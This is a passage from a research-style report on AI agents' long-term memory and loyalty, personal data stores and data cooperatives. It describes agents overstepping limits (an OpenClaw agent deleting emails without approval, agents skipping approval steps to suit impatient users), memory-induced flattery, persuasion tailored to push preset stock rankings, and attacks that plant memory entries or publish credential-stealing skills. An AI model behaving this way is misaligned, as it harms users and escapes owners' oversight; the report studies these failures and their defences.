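All five systems are open-source software that a company or an individual could run. The weakness comes with long-term memory, whoever holds it. Ownership affects who else can write to the memory and who monitors it.

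### Businesses already try to plant entries

In February, Microsoft (2026) described a commercial use of the technique. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. It opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor may never read the second instruction.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools produce the buttons, so a company needs little skill to add one.

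These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant saved the entry or whether anyone bought something because of it. It also notes that some behaviour it had seen earlier no longer worked after assistants gained protections. However, the search covered only links in emails, so it would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

A planted entry can affect advice without naming a company. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term versus whole life insurance. With neutral memory, the models almost always explained the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference, DeepSeek's model named one option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers, Google's Gemini in 80% and GLM in 38%, while Claude Haiku ignored the planted line. A stored preference for short answers had the same effect less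 often, in 3% to 38% of answers depending on the model.

The experiment shows how an agent can stop presenting the comparison that would let Ruth notice steering, but it doesn't show steering itself, because nobody paid for these recommendations. Ruth might delete the memory "always recommend this airline" on sight, but "likes short answers" looks harmless and could even be true.

### OpenClaw and memory on the user's own machine

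The largest trial of user-held agent memory so far is probably OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders. *Agents Unleashed* reports that after OpenClaw became popular in late January, people installed it millions of times within days, and that Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought them to run it.

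OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 15 February (Willison, 2026) and about 373,000 by 19 May (Star History, 2026). A star is only a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest better than use. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported in September that a major new version changed memory and security, so incidents from the early months may not reflect how the current software behaves.

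OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files. One holds the user's preferences, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. A background process called dreaming moves useful material from the daily notes into the long-term file and records its changes in a diary the user can review. According to OpenClaw's documentation, there is "no hidden state". Ruth could open the file in a text editor and delete the sentence about the expensive airline herself.

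Other companies can receive the contents of Ruth's files even if she keeps them at home. OpenClaw loads the main files at the start of a session, so if she uses a commercial model, its provider receives them in the prompt. By default, memory search also relies on OpenAI to convert text into numbers that represent its meaning. Ruth can choose local alternatives for both the search and the agent's model, but smaller local models are less capable.

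The best-known accident happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In posts quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation and lost her instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete emails.

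Afterwards the agent saved a rule in its memory to get explicit approval first. This is weak protection because, according to OpenClaw's documentation, memory "does not enforce policy", and anything that must not happen should be controlled by separate approval settings. The same is true of Ruth's rule about the cheapest fare. If her long-term file grows past a set limit, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but gives the model a shortened copy, which might leave out her rule.

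Other people suffered deliberate attacks through skills, which are OpenClaw add-ons that users download from a public marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. An attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill gains complete control of the agent's identity because nothing separates the skill from the agent's own powers.

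OpenClaw can also work in the background, reading material the user never sees. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that ordinary requests to save a session could carry misleading social-media content into long-term memory. Without web search, this content influenced later sessions in an average of 18% of trials with the weakest request to save and 76% with the strongest. OpenClaw's automatic process for building long-term memory currently does not use background sessions.

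### Which of these failures are disloyalty?

Nobody gained from the deletion of Yue's emails, so it was a failure of competence. The malicious skills were a failure of security, because they gave thieves access that the user never meant to grant. Neither case shows an agent favouring its operator over its user. The person who installs OpenClaw is also its operator, so no outside company writes its standing instructions to earn a commission.

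Commercial planting combines the two problems. The airline exploits a security weakness, but the result for Ruth is the same as if her operator had taken a commission. She pays $790, and the agent tells her that this suits her preferences. Better security could fix this without changing how anyone earns money, but it would not stop an operator from steering her on purpose.

If Ruth keeps the memory herself, she no longer depends on the operator's honesty about what the file contains, but she has to worry about every program on her computer that can write to it.

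### Accurate memories can cause harm too

A memory with no false entries can still be used against its owner, because the agent can learn from it which arguments will work on her. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 people. Each participant ranked three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, but the evidence and recommendation stayed the same.

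With this tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved further towards the AI's ranking. The researchers separately varied whether the AI's manner of speaking matched the participant's personality, and this had no reliable effect on rankings.

Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness did not detectably change. This weakens users' threat to leave, because people who feel influenced but think no worse of the adviser have little reason to switch.

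The result comes from one kind of decision, and the wider evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages tailored to a person's profile persuaded no better than general ones. Tailoring might matter more when the personal details are relevant to the choice, as age is to an investment. Ruth's store could withhold her age and values from an agent that only books flights. But an agent that gives financial advice needs some of those details to do it well, and the same details would help it sell her something.

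Memory can also make an agent too agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as stored beliefs or attributes swaying an answer that should be neutral. If Ruth's file records that she distrusts budget airlines, an agent might agree that they are unsafe instead of giving her the accident statistics.

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this and two related failures in OpenClaw and three other memory systems, each with six language models. Most such systems retrieve the memories closest in meaning to the request. A memory can be close in meaning but not belong in the answer, as when a user's private medical condition appears in an email to colleagues. The table gives averages across the six models.

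| Failure | Without memory | OpenClaw | Range across the four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user when it should be neutral | 19% | 44% | 40–45% |
| Using a memory from an unrelated part of life | Not reported | 31% | 27–31% |
| Changing safety settings to suit the user's personality | 39% | 61% | 61–76% |

In the last of these tests, a note that the user was impatient could lead the agent to skip checks or approval steps in unrelated professional work. The agent was arguably trying to please the user, but it gave a passing trait more weight than the task allowed.

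The test cases targeted these failures, so the rates are much higher than a user should expect in daily use. A language model also graded the results. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. With OpenClaw's memory, GPT-5.1 was too agreeable in 8.5% of cases and the small open model Qwen-3-8B in 88%. The choice of memory system made far less difference. If Ruth moved to a small model at home to keep her file private, she might get an agent that flattered her more.

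### Who guards the memory better?

A company can see attacks on many people at once. Microsoft found the promotional buttons by searching email traffic for a pattern, while a single user would have seen at most one odd link. A company can also filter known attacks for all its users without asking them to do anything. But it only has reason to block attacks by outsiders. If the $790 airline is the company's partner, the company gains nothing by deleting a line that favours the airline.

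Ruth knows better than any security team whether she prefers that airline. But that only helps if she reads the file and recognises an entry that matters. Before the accident, Yue deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in her agent's files. She said afterwards that she might have missed something. If someone who works on AI safety can't be sure what is in her own agent's files, most people will probably do worse.

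OpenClaw's guide lists a security audit and ready-made safer settings, but users have to apply them. OpenClaw's security model also assumes one trusted operator per installation, and according to its documentation, people who don't trust each other should run separate installations.

A company with a security team can probably protect most people's memory stores from strangers better than they can themselves, but only someone outside the company can protect them from the company's own interests. Ruth could get some of both protections by renting space for her store from a host that sells no travel, and paying it to check new entries while she decides what stays. The host would have to read her memory to do this, so she would give up some privacy. MemoryDojo and *Beyond Similarity* compare memory software rather than who keeps the memory, so they can't show how much safer this would be.

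### What the remedies can fix

The most developed remedy is to record where each entry came from and limit what it can do. SAFE-Mem sorts entries into five kinds, in rising order of power over the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. It then works out the highest kind that the source has the authority to establish. A web page can establish only a description, while the user's own words can establish anything up to a permission. The entry then counts as whichever is lower:

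effective level = min(kind of entry, authority of its source)

If a web page claims that Ruth prefers an airline, the memory entry counts as a description, even though it looks like a preference. The agent can tell her what the page claimed, but can't use the claim to choose her ticket. Anything the agent writes gets the lowest authority of any material it was reading, so a planted claim can't gain authority when the agent repeats it.

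Li and colleagues tested this with 2,999 attacks on agents running on four models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 11% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. With the SAFE-Mem defence, they succeeded in 1.5% to 6%. A stricter defence, TMA-NM, did slightly better on most of the models, at 0.5% to 2.7%. But agents using TMA-NM could recall only 2% to 10% of what users had explicitly asked them to remember, compared with 83% to 86% for agents using SAFE-Mem.

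These results assume that the software records the source correctly and that an attacker cannot write directly to the store. The second assumption is less safe for files on a home computer, because a malicious skill with access to the disk can edit them. The promotional buttons make the first assumption doubtful, because their text arrives as the user's own message. A system that trusts the user's messages would give a company's request to be remembered the highest authority, so the software would have to mark text that a link had filled in. Memories that Ruth pastes in from an old assistant present the same problem, because even the old assistant's guesses would count as her words.

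OpenClaw already uses a simpler version. It labels each piece of indexed memory as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and stores the label outside the text so that the text can't change it. The dreaming process leaves out untrusted material. After the agent reads something from the internet, everything it writes in that turn counts as untrusted. According to OpenClaw's documentation, other tools can still write to the files directly, and the labels don't make the agent immune to poisoning.

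User approval could catch what the labels miss, but only if requests are rare enough that people read them. A store could use SAFE-Mem's ranking to decide when to ask. For example, it could save descriptions without asking but show Ruth the exact wording and source of any new preference, rule or permission. OpenClaw's diary lets users review changes after they are made, but the agent may already have acted on them by then.

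Showing the source would also help her judge an entry. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces each inference about a person to the messages behind it. They asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to assess 215 inferences about themselves. The participants were more often curious than upset, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected. Others accepted an inference as accurate but wanted to limit who could use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using it than with the company that ran the assistant. Approving an entry and deciding who may read it should therefore be separate choices.

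Separate memory compartments limit how far both planted and genuine entries spread. If Ruth's travel agent can't read her medical notes, it can't mention them to an airline. Compartments do less against a planted preference for an airline, because it would sit in the travel compartment, where it does the damage. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from different fields, planted instructions mostly took effect in the field they targeted, though with four of the five systems they sometimes affected other fields too.

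Fixed compartments can also block useful facts, such as a knee operation that explains why Ruth needs an aisle seat. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small filter, MemGate, to check whether each memory is relevant to the current request. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, it cut the use of unrelated memories from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the agent's score on a test of long-term recall rose slightly. The filter is only 35 megabytes, so it could run on almost any home computer.

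Expiry dates suit facts that go out of date, such as a budget for one trip. They also limit how long a planted entry can last, but only if copies expire with the original. In MemoryDojo, agents wrote new entries after acting on the planted one, so a store that timed each entry's expiry from when it was written would keep renewing the false preference. Deletion can also miss copies. OpenClaw's command for forgetting a conversation removes the entries it can trace to that conversation, but according to the documentation, paraphrases, exported files and other agents' copies need a separate check. If Ruth deletes the line about the expensive airline, she should also look for notes her agent wrote while relying on it.

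## What happened when personal data stores were put into use?

People installed OpenClaw because it could sort their email and manage their calendars, and it also kept its memory files on their own machines. The personal data stores built on Solid instead started by offering people control of their data, and their backers expected useful applications to follow.

Hardly any of these stores ran an agent, so their history contains little evidence about loyalty. The evidence is mostly about control of data, particularly whether people and companies will use a store that the user controls. This matters to Ruth because she can't move her agent's memory to a store that has closed, or to one that no booking agent can read.

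### Solid's first trials

In 2018 Berners-Lee wrote that Solid would change a system in which people hand their data to "digital giants in exchange for perceived value". He and John Bruce had founded Inrupt to build a business on Solid. When Inrupt launched a version for large organisations, ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* named four early adopters: Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the BBC, NatWest bank and the government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium.

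Under the NHS plan, patients would keep medical records and health app readings in their pods and choose which doctors, relatives and carers could see them. ITPro gives no patient count or results. Inrupt later said the BBC project let people watch television together online and gave them access to their own viewing data. Inrupt also worked with a British bank, presumably NatWest, to show customers how their data were used.

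Inrupt describes both projects in the past tense and gives no user numbers or evaluation, which is consistent with either a completed, successful experiment or a failure. In both projects, the institution already held the data it put in the pod. A pod is much better than an ordinary account only when somebody else can use the data in it, such as a rival broadcaster that recommends programmes based on a person's BBC history.

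### Pods for 6.5 million people

The government of Flanders went much further and set up a public company, Athumi, to help businesses, citizens and public bodies share data. According to the Belgian trade magazine Computable, Flanders put in €20 million and expected Athumi to break even by 2026. Inrupt, which supplied the server software, said all 6.5 million Flemings would be able to activate a pod.

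The first service went live in May 2023 with the recruitment company Randstad. According to Inrupt, public bodies in Flanders can look up a person's diplomas in an official database, but private recruiters can't. To use the service, a job seeker creates a pod through the government's website and asks the government to copy her diplomas into it. She then chooses which ones the recruiter may see, and for how long. The recruiter gets a certified copy, so nobody has to scan a certificate or check that it is genuine.

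This is a sensible use of a pod, but most people need it only when they look for a job. Other uses were at an earlier stage. Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), describes feasibility studies on student certificates and home energy ratings, a completed health trial, and test environments for a broadcaster, a research institute and a Dutch media consortium. Athumi lost €4.3 million that year on revenue of €289,387, which is not surprising for a company in its first year.

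Athumi also runs data platforms that don't use pods, and these grew quickly. Builders use one to find out where cables and pipes are before they dig. Another supplies the official information people need to sell a home. Athumi reports that every Flemish municipality, notary and estate agent had joined the property platform, and that from January 2024 all requests for this information in a property transfer had to go through it.

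According to the Flemish government's accounts for 2024, the property platform had almost twice as many paid transactions as forecast in the revised budget. Athumi's sales income reached €39.1 million, but much of this was municipal fees that it collected and passed on (€23.7 million in the revised budget). Households paid Athumi €439,000, all for property and cable information. Solid appears in the accounts only as one of four platforms with development costs. The government also put in €9.5 million of capital that year for investments that Athumi couldn't finance from its own income.

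Athumi's chief executive and chief technology officer presented newer figures at a conference in June (De Vidts and Van Den Brande, 2026, *Sovereign Data Spaces*). They reported 13,396 connected organisations and more than 23 million transactions, and put the benefits of Athumi's work at €86.8 million and its costs at €18.5 million. These figures cover the whole company, not just its pods. The two executives called pods "a powerful building block" but "not a silver bullet".

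None of these sources gives the number of citizens who have a pod or the number who use one. The numbers may be small, since a company that counts its transactions this carefully would probably announce large ones, but this is a guess. Some of the people who shared a diploma may still have valued the service.

Comparing the two services is still useful because the same company ran both in the same region. Nobody could sell a home in Flanders without the property information, and every organisation that held or needed it was on the platform. Job seekers, however, could always email a scan of their diploma instead of using the other service.

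The Flemish pods also show that control of data can be shared. According to Inrupt, an organisation may ask citizens for data only after Athumi's advisory committee and board have approved it. If Ruth lived in Ghent, she couldn't connect just any booking agent she liked. Requiring approval keeps out some dishonest companies but also makes it harder to introduce new applications.

### What people say they want

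Flanders has unusually good survey evidence on demand for personal data stores. *SOLIDMonitor* (Maes, Bourgeus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,500 Flemings in July and August 2024. About 71% thought using a personal data store was a good idea, and 50% planned to use one. The share planning to use one had been 49% in 2022 and 50% in 2023, so the launch of the pods in between had made no visible difference.

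Even 50% is probably too high as a forecast of actual use. Before answering, respondents read a description that listed only the advantages of data stores, such as privacy, security and fewer accounts to create. Saying they planned to use one also committed them to nothing. Maes and colleagues note a wide gap between liking the idea and intending to use it, and they conclude that people are still waiting for concrete applications.

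In one part of the survey, 642 people read about an AI assistant that would use data from a user's store to book trips, plan appointments and monitor her health. Only 24% planned to use it, though the share was 44% among those aged 18 to 24.

The two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that adding an AI assistant halves the appeal of a data store. According to the notes under the tables, the 50% includes everyone who at least somewhat agreed, while the 24% includes only people who agreed more firmly. The description also suggested that users might form an emotional bond with the assistant and tell it their deepest fears, which could have put off people who only wanted a flight booked. People's experience of AI agents has also changed a great deal since the summer of 2024.

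Only 14% of respondents said they would pay for such an assistant, and they would pay at most €15.90 a month, although the survey had told them that ChatGPT cost €22.50. Of those willing to pay, 42% were mainly interested in the privacy, or about 6% of all respondents. The rest mainly wanted a more personal service. A company that runs a personal data store will therefore find it difficult to fund itself from what users pay for control of their data.

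### Inrupt looks for other customers

Inrupt now sells companies a wallet that holds personal data alongside payment cards, tickets and identity documents, and makes them available to an AI system if the user gives permission. Bruce (2025), in *Why Agentic Wallets™?*, tells businesses that a wallet would give them direct contact with each customer, with no platform in between "taking the lion's share of the value".

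Bruce Schneier, a security expert who joined Inrupt in 2019, wrote in *Privacy for Agentic AI* (May 2025) that Inrupt and Visa had worked together for more than two years and completed a proof of concept. They were setting up a test environment where shops, banks and AI companies could try the wallets. Early demonstrations were running, but Schneier reported no use by the public.

Inrupt had not released its own agent, Charlie, by June 2026. The company wrote in *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) that "Charlie is coming" through banks, telephone companies, retailers and other businesses with loyal customers. Bruce says that when Berners-Lee first described Charlie, around 2017, they expected it to take twenty years.

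Selling through companies solves the problem of reaching users. A bank already has millions of customers, knows who they are, and can put a wallet in an app they open every week.

But it also changes who the store's operator has to please. According to Inrupt's account of the June event, Bruce warned companies that AI platforms would come between them and their customers, and offered an alternative in which the value of the relationship returns to the company the customer chose. That company may be selling her something, and its agent would then have the same reason to steer her as any other agent a seller lends to a customer.

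Her control of the data would also have limits. Inrupt says that the vault "remains under the control of a trusted entity", such as a bank or government, while access to its contents depends on the user's consent. This is a reasonable arrangement for people who don't want to run a server, but they may not trust the entity. When Maes and colleagues asked Flemings whom they would trust to provide a data store, 65% named the Flemish government, 46% banks, 21% telephone companies, 13% online retailers, 8% big international internet companies and 5% start-ups.

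### Why have the stores spread so slowly?

Stanford HAI's workshop report covers earlier stores briefly and attributes Solid's slow progress to the trouble of hosting a pod, the shortage of applications, and the difficulty of setting permissions in ordinary language. Companies' reluctance to supply data and the lack of revenue also belong on the list. The two Flemish services allow a rough comparison of these explanations.

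| Scheme | Did organisations have to supply data? | When did it help the user? | Who mainly paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish pods | No, though the government supplied diplomas | When applying for a job | Government |
| Flemish property platform | Yes, in practice | When selling a home | Users, by the transaction |

Effort probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Flemings didn't have to host anything, and the diploma service created the pod during a job application. In the survey by Maes and colleagues, 68% expected a data store to be easy to learn to use. People may be wrong about that before they try one, but most were evidently not held back because they expected it to be difficult.

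The shortage of applications explains more. People don't open a store that has no applications, and developers won't write any until the store has users. A pod that holds only a diploma is useful to its owner once every few years. The owner would need perhaps a dozen such uses to open it every week, and each use requires a different organisation to change its systems. The Flemish property platform avoided the problem because everyone joined at about the same time.

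They had a strong reason to join, because from January 2024 every request for this information went through the platform. Companies have no such reason to supply data to a pod. Their reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than the effort required, but one comparison isn't enough to prove this.

Lack of revenue is partly a result of the other problems, because a store with many users could find someone to charge. Without revenue from users, some stores have relied on other sources of money. Flanders paid for its pods with public money, and Inrupt sells to companies that want closer contact with their customers. Being paid by someone other than the user can give a store's operator a conflict of interest, much as it can for an agent's operator.

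### Do language models remove the obstacles?

Stanford HAI argues that a user-held memory is more feasible now than it was for earlier stores, because people can state and update their preferences in ordinary language instead of filling in forms. A single memory is also more useful to agents that work across many applications, since users would otherwise have to explain themselves to each application.

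The first point is convincing. The workshop found that relying on people to add data deliberately creates a burden that doesn't scale, and a language model can do much of that work. It can also help with permissions. Maes and colleagues asked people how they wanted to control their data. While 61% preferred to do it entirely themselves, 32% wanted help from an algorithm that learned their preferences, as did 55% of those aged 18 to 24. But an algorithm that decides who sees Ruth's data is another piece of software that could favour somebody else.

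User-held stores have become easier to fill, but the same convenience helps their competitors. An ordinary commercial assistant builds up its memory from conversations, with no extra work for the user. Stanford HAI observes that people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box.

Language models also ease the shortage of applications. One agent can read receipts, travel records and medical letters without a separate program for each, so a store could be useful from the first day with a single application. OpenClaw's popularity supports this, although it attracted people willing to install experimental software.

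Language models change the supply of data much less. The workshop report acknowledges that the platforms best able to build a detailed memory of a person also gain the most from keeping it on their own systems. It calls for open standards, trials in education, health and employment, and federal privacy law in the United States. Trials in those fields make sense given the Flemish diploma service, because public bodies hold much of the data and can decide to supply it. In one of the report's examples, a family moves to another state and lets the new clinic read a child's vaccination record. The clinic has an immediate use for the record, much as a recruiter has for a diploma.

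Revenue may even become a bigger problem, since somebody has to pay for the model as well as the storage.

### A store with agents

Examples of agents running on personal data stores are rare. *Three Agents, One Personal Context*, from DataPal, a company that offers such stores, describes three that the company has put into production. The Buyer Agent reads and writes a user's buying intentions. The Requirements Detail Agent asks what the user wants, including budget, deadline and favourite brands, and saves the answers as a detailed request. Smart Receipts takes confirmation emails that the user forwards and turns them into a purchase history, using a model that DataPal runs locally. The software signs a record of each action and saves it in the user's store.

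DataPal says that each agent's only job is to serve the user. It doesn't report how many people use the agents or any test of whether they do serve the user, and it is still looking for partners for further trials. It has made progress on control of data by showing that an agent can log in to a store, read from it, write to it and leave a signed record.

Ruth's purchase history could help her a little in judging whether her agent is loyal. If she kept her receipts for several years, another agent could check whether she tended to pay more than the usual fare. But a single receipt, like an access log, wouldn't show which cheaper tickets her agent had passed over.

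The detailed request gives a loyal agent far more information than a few search keywords would, and DataPal's design releases it only to companies that accept her terms. But an airline that accepted them would also see her $800 limit, which it could use against her.

As DataPal describes them, none of the three agents picks a product, so they have fewer chances to steer the user than a booking agent does. The agent that asks questions could still steer the user through its choice of questions, as in Li's headphone experiment. The one-sided answers would then stay in the user's data store, where other agents could read them.

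## Have data trusts and cooperatives served their members?

Even if Ruth kept every record of her travels in her own store, she would have little bargaining power. An airline that wants to know what travellers like her will pay can learn most of it from other people's data, so it loses little if she refuses to share hers. People set up data cooperatives and data trusts so that they could bargain as a group. Their history provides evidence mostly about who controls data and how much money it earns, and much less about loyalty, because few of them have run software that acts for their members.

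### Why one person's data earns so little

Suppose Ruth and her sister have similar jobs and take similar trips. A company wants to know how much each would pay for a flight. Each sister values keeping this private at $100, and the company would gain $70 from knowing it about either of them. Neither sister should sell the information, because she would lose more than the company would gain.

But because the sisters are so alike, data about one of them removes 80% of the company's uncertainty about the other. (In the usual statistical model this share is the square of the correlation, which here is about 0.89.)

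| Who sells | Harm to the sister | Harm to Ruth | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sister | $100 | $80 | $126 |
| Both | $100 | $100 | $140 |

The company can pay Ruth's sister $100 for her data and still gain $26. The sister breaks even, while Ruth loses $80 and receives nothing. Ruth can still refuse to sell her own data, but that now protects only $20 worth of privacy and denies the company only $14. If the sisters decided together, they would want at least $180 for the sister's data. The company would pay no more than $126, so there would be no sale.

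Economists call this effect on Ruth a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that it lowers the price of everyone's data and leads people to share more than is good for them as a group. Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily help. Among other remedies, the paper proposes that before a platform receives a person's data, a mediator remove the part that reveals something about other people.

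Data can be used against consumers even after their names are removed. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan model a company that buys data from consumers and resells what it learns to a seller. The company profits most when it hides each consumer's identity and passes on only what the data show about overall demand. One person's record barely changes that estimate, so each person accepts very little money for it. An airline could learn from such data that travellers on Ruth's route will pay $790, even if it never sees her name.

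Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, call the same difficulty the "shared-blanket" problem. For example, someone who uploads her genetic data to a genealogy site also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. They conclude that individual consent is often inadequate and that groups should make some of these decisions.

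The argument for deciding together is strong, but a cooperative may still have little power. The two sisters can block the sale because there are only two of them. If 5,000 travellers join a cooperative and five million similar travellers stay outside, the company can learn about the members from the non-members' data. A group can gain power by withholding data only if it includes most of the people who resemble its members or holds data that buyers want and can't get elsewhere.

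Pooling data to learn something, such as what other people paid for the Lisbon flight, is much easier, because it works even if most travellers never join.

### Trustees answer to courts, boards to voters

A trustee owes the beneficiaries a duty of loyalty, which English courts have long applied strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits to the child, even though the child could not have obtained the renewal.

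Ruth could demand the money on the same principle if a trustee of her data ran her booking agent and secretly took a $40 commission, even if she was happy with the ticket. Whether a trust can hold data at all is less certain, because English law does not clearly treat data as property. Many proposals therefore have trustees manage people's legal rights over their data, such as the right to demand a copy.

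Members of a cooperative elect its board, usually with one vote each, and can replace directors who serve them badly. Directors also have legal duties, but they generally owe these to the cooperative as a whole, whose interests may conflict with those of an individual member.

In an earlier version of their report (January 2025), Nicole and colleagues prefer cooperatives because members vote on how to use their data, can opt out of particular deals and share the income. They describe trusts as more top-down. This structure can also be an advantage, since a trustee's duty continues even if members stop attending meetings. But beneficiaries of a trust have to discover a breach before they can take it to court, just as members of a cooperative have to discover one before they can vote against the board.

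Both duties bind the people who manage the data. Suppose trustees license Ruth's travel records to a booking company. They must choose the company carefully and negotiate in her interest, but the company's agent owes her only what the contract or some other law requires. If the contract limits what the agent may read but doesn't mention commissions, the agent can favour the $790 ticket without breaching it. The trustee's duty or the members' votes govern the agent only if the organisation runs the agent itself or hires someone to run it on the organisation's terms.

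### What the best-known schemes achieved

Driver's Seat, a cooperative of American ride-hailing and delivery drivers founded in 2019, came closest to giving its members a service like a loyal agent. Companies such as Uber hold detailed records of every trip while drivers see only fragments, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*, so the cooperative's app collected data from the drivers themselves. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Using Data to Boost Incomes and Agency*, the app showed drivers which services and trips paid the most and gave each one a personal analysis.

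The cooperative advised drivers rather than acting for them, but the conflict of interest in Ruth's case was largely absent. Drivers owned the cooperative, so it had no obvious reason to favour Uber over a rival. It planned to earn money by selling the collected data to local and state governments. The DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat* lists the intended uses as planning, policy and enforcement. Enforcement could have put the cooperative's income in conflict with the interests of some members, if a city used the data to catch drivers who broke its rules.

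The plan didn't produce enough money. Nicole and colleagues report that Driver's Seat was "financially unsustainable" as a cooperative, although most of its services continue under a different legal structure. Drivers presumably lost their votes over those services in the change. In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed finding funding and competing for market share as the cooperative's main challenges. The entry gives ten members and ten workers, which may describe the staff rather than everyone who used the app.

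Salus Coop, in Catalonia, pooled its members' health data but failed to find buyers. Nicole and colleagues explain that pharmaceutical companies had already acquired the profitable data. Salus could add information about members' income, social status and air quality, which can help predict illness, but neither drug companies nor healthcare providers would pay for it. Being the only supplier of this information therefore gave Salus no bargaining power.

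MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, avoided part of this problem by not promising people money. Account holders deposited copies of their health data and chose which research projects could use them. In one project, people with hay fever used an app to record their symptoms for scientists. For people who want to help medical research, choosing the project is a benefit even without payment. However, people could use an account without joining the cooperative, so many people whose data it held may have had no vote.

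Two other well-known schemes never had members. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it proposed an independent body, first called a civic data trust, to decide who could collect data there. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising the company, resigned because Sidewalk Labs would not require other companies to remove identifying details at the point of collection. Sidewalk Labs later said the body would not be a legal trust. The public agency in charge of the waterfront had the proposal dropped in 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

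The data trust had already failed before the pandemic, which may have ended the project. The company that wanted to build the district had also designed the trust that would supervise it, and the residents who were supposed to benefit had not yet moved in.

In Britain, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes data sharing, ran three data trust pilots with government support in 2018 and 2019. They covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city data in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots produced designs and recommendations but no operating trust. The ODI's legal advisers thought trust law was a poor fit for these projects and that contracts or a company would work better. Most of the data came from organisations, so the pilots did not test whether a trustee would protect somebody like Ruth.

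### Europe's register of data intermediaries

The European Union tried to create a market for neutral organisations of this kind. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers services, including data cooperatives, that connect people or companies who have data with those who want to use it. When such a service helps individuals exercise their rights, the Act requires it to act in their best interest, which is already close to a duty of loyalty over data.

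According to the European Commission's public register, an intermediary may charge for arranging the exchange of data, but it can't sell the data for its own profit or use them to develop its own product. It must keep the service legally separate from its other business, and its prices can't depend on whether a customer also buys something else from it.

The European Commission had expected 100 to 150 of these services. PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025) counted 24 in July 2025, eight of them Dutch. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counted 27 by November, and the register has since grown to 33. France has twelve and the Netherlands ten, while most member states have none.

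Ruth could join few of these organisations. The register includes Athumi, the Flemish public company, Yivi, a Dutch app for proving facts about oneself, and Health-RI, which helps researchers share health data. Others handle legal, property or space data. Two French services have "DataTrust" in their names, but the name doesn't give them the duties of an English trustee, and French law has no direct equivalent of the English trust. The register is therefore better evidence about the market for data sharing in general than about collective bargaining by individuals.

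Governments caused some of the delay. In May 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 18 member states that had not named an authority to supervise the services, and six still hadn't done so by November 2025. Half of the intermediaries that responded at a meeting of the EU's expert board on data said the requirement to set up a separate legal entity was especially burdensome. Others objected to limits on enriching data and analysing them across sectors, because these limits stopped them from offering services that customers might pay for.

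The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would make registration voluntary for data intermediaries and drop the requirement for a separate entity. The Commission estimates that an intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year, and that this change would save about 17%. It expects 21 to 36 more services, but it calculated this from a starting point of 150 services. Only 27 existed, and the same assumptions applied to that number would give about four to six more.

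Even that may be too many if the aim is to help cooperatives. A cooperative that only manages its members' data is already a separate legal entity, so it would save nothing. The savings would go to companies that also run other businesses, and their interests are more likely to conflict with those of the people sharing data.

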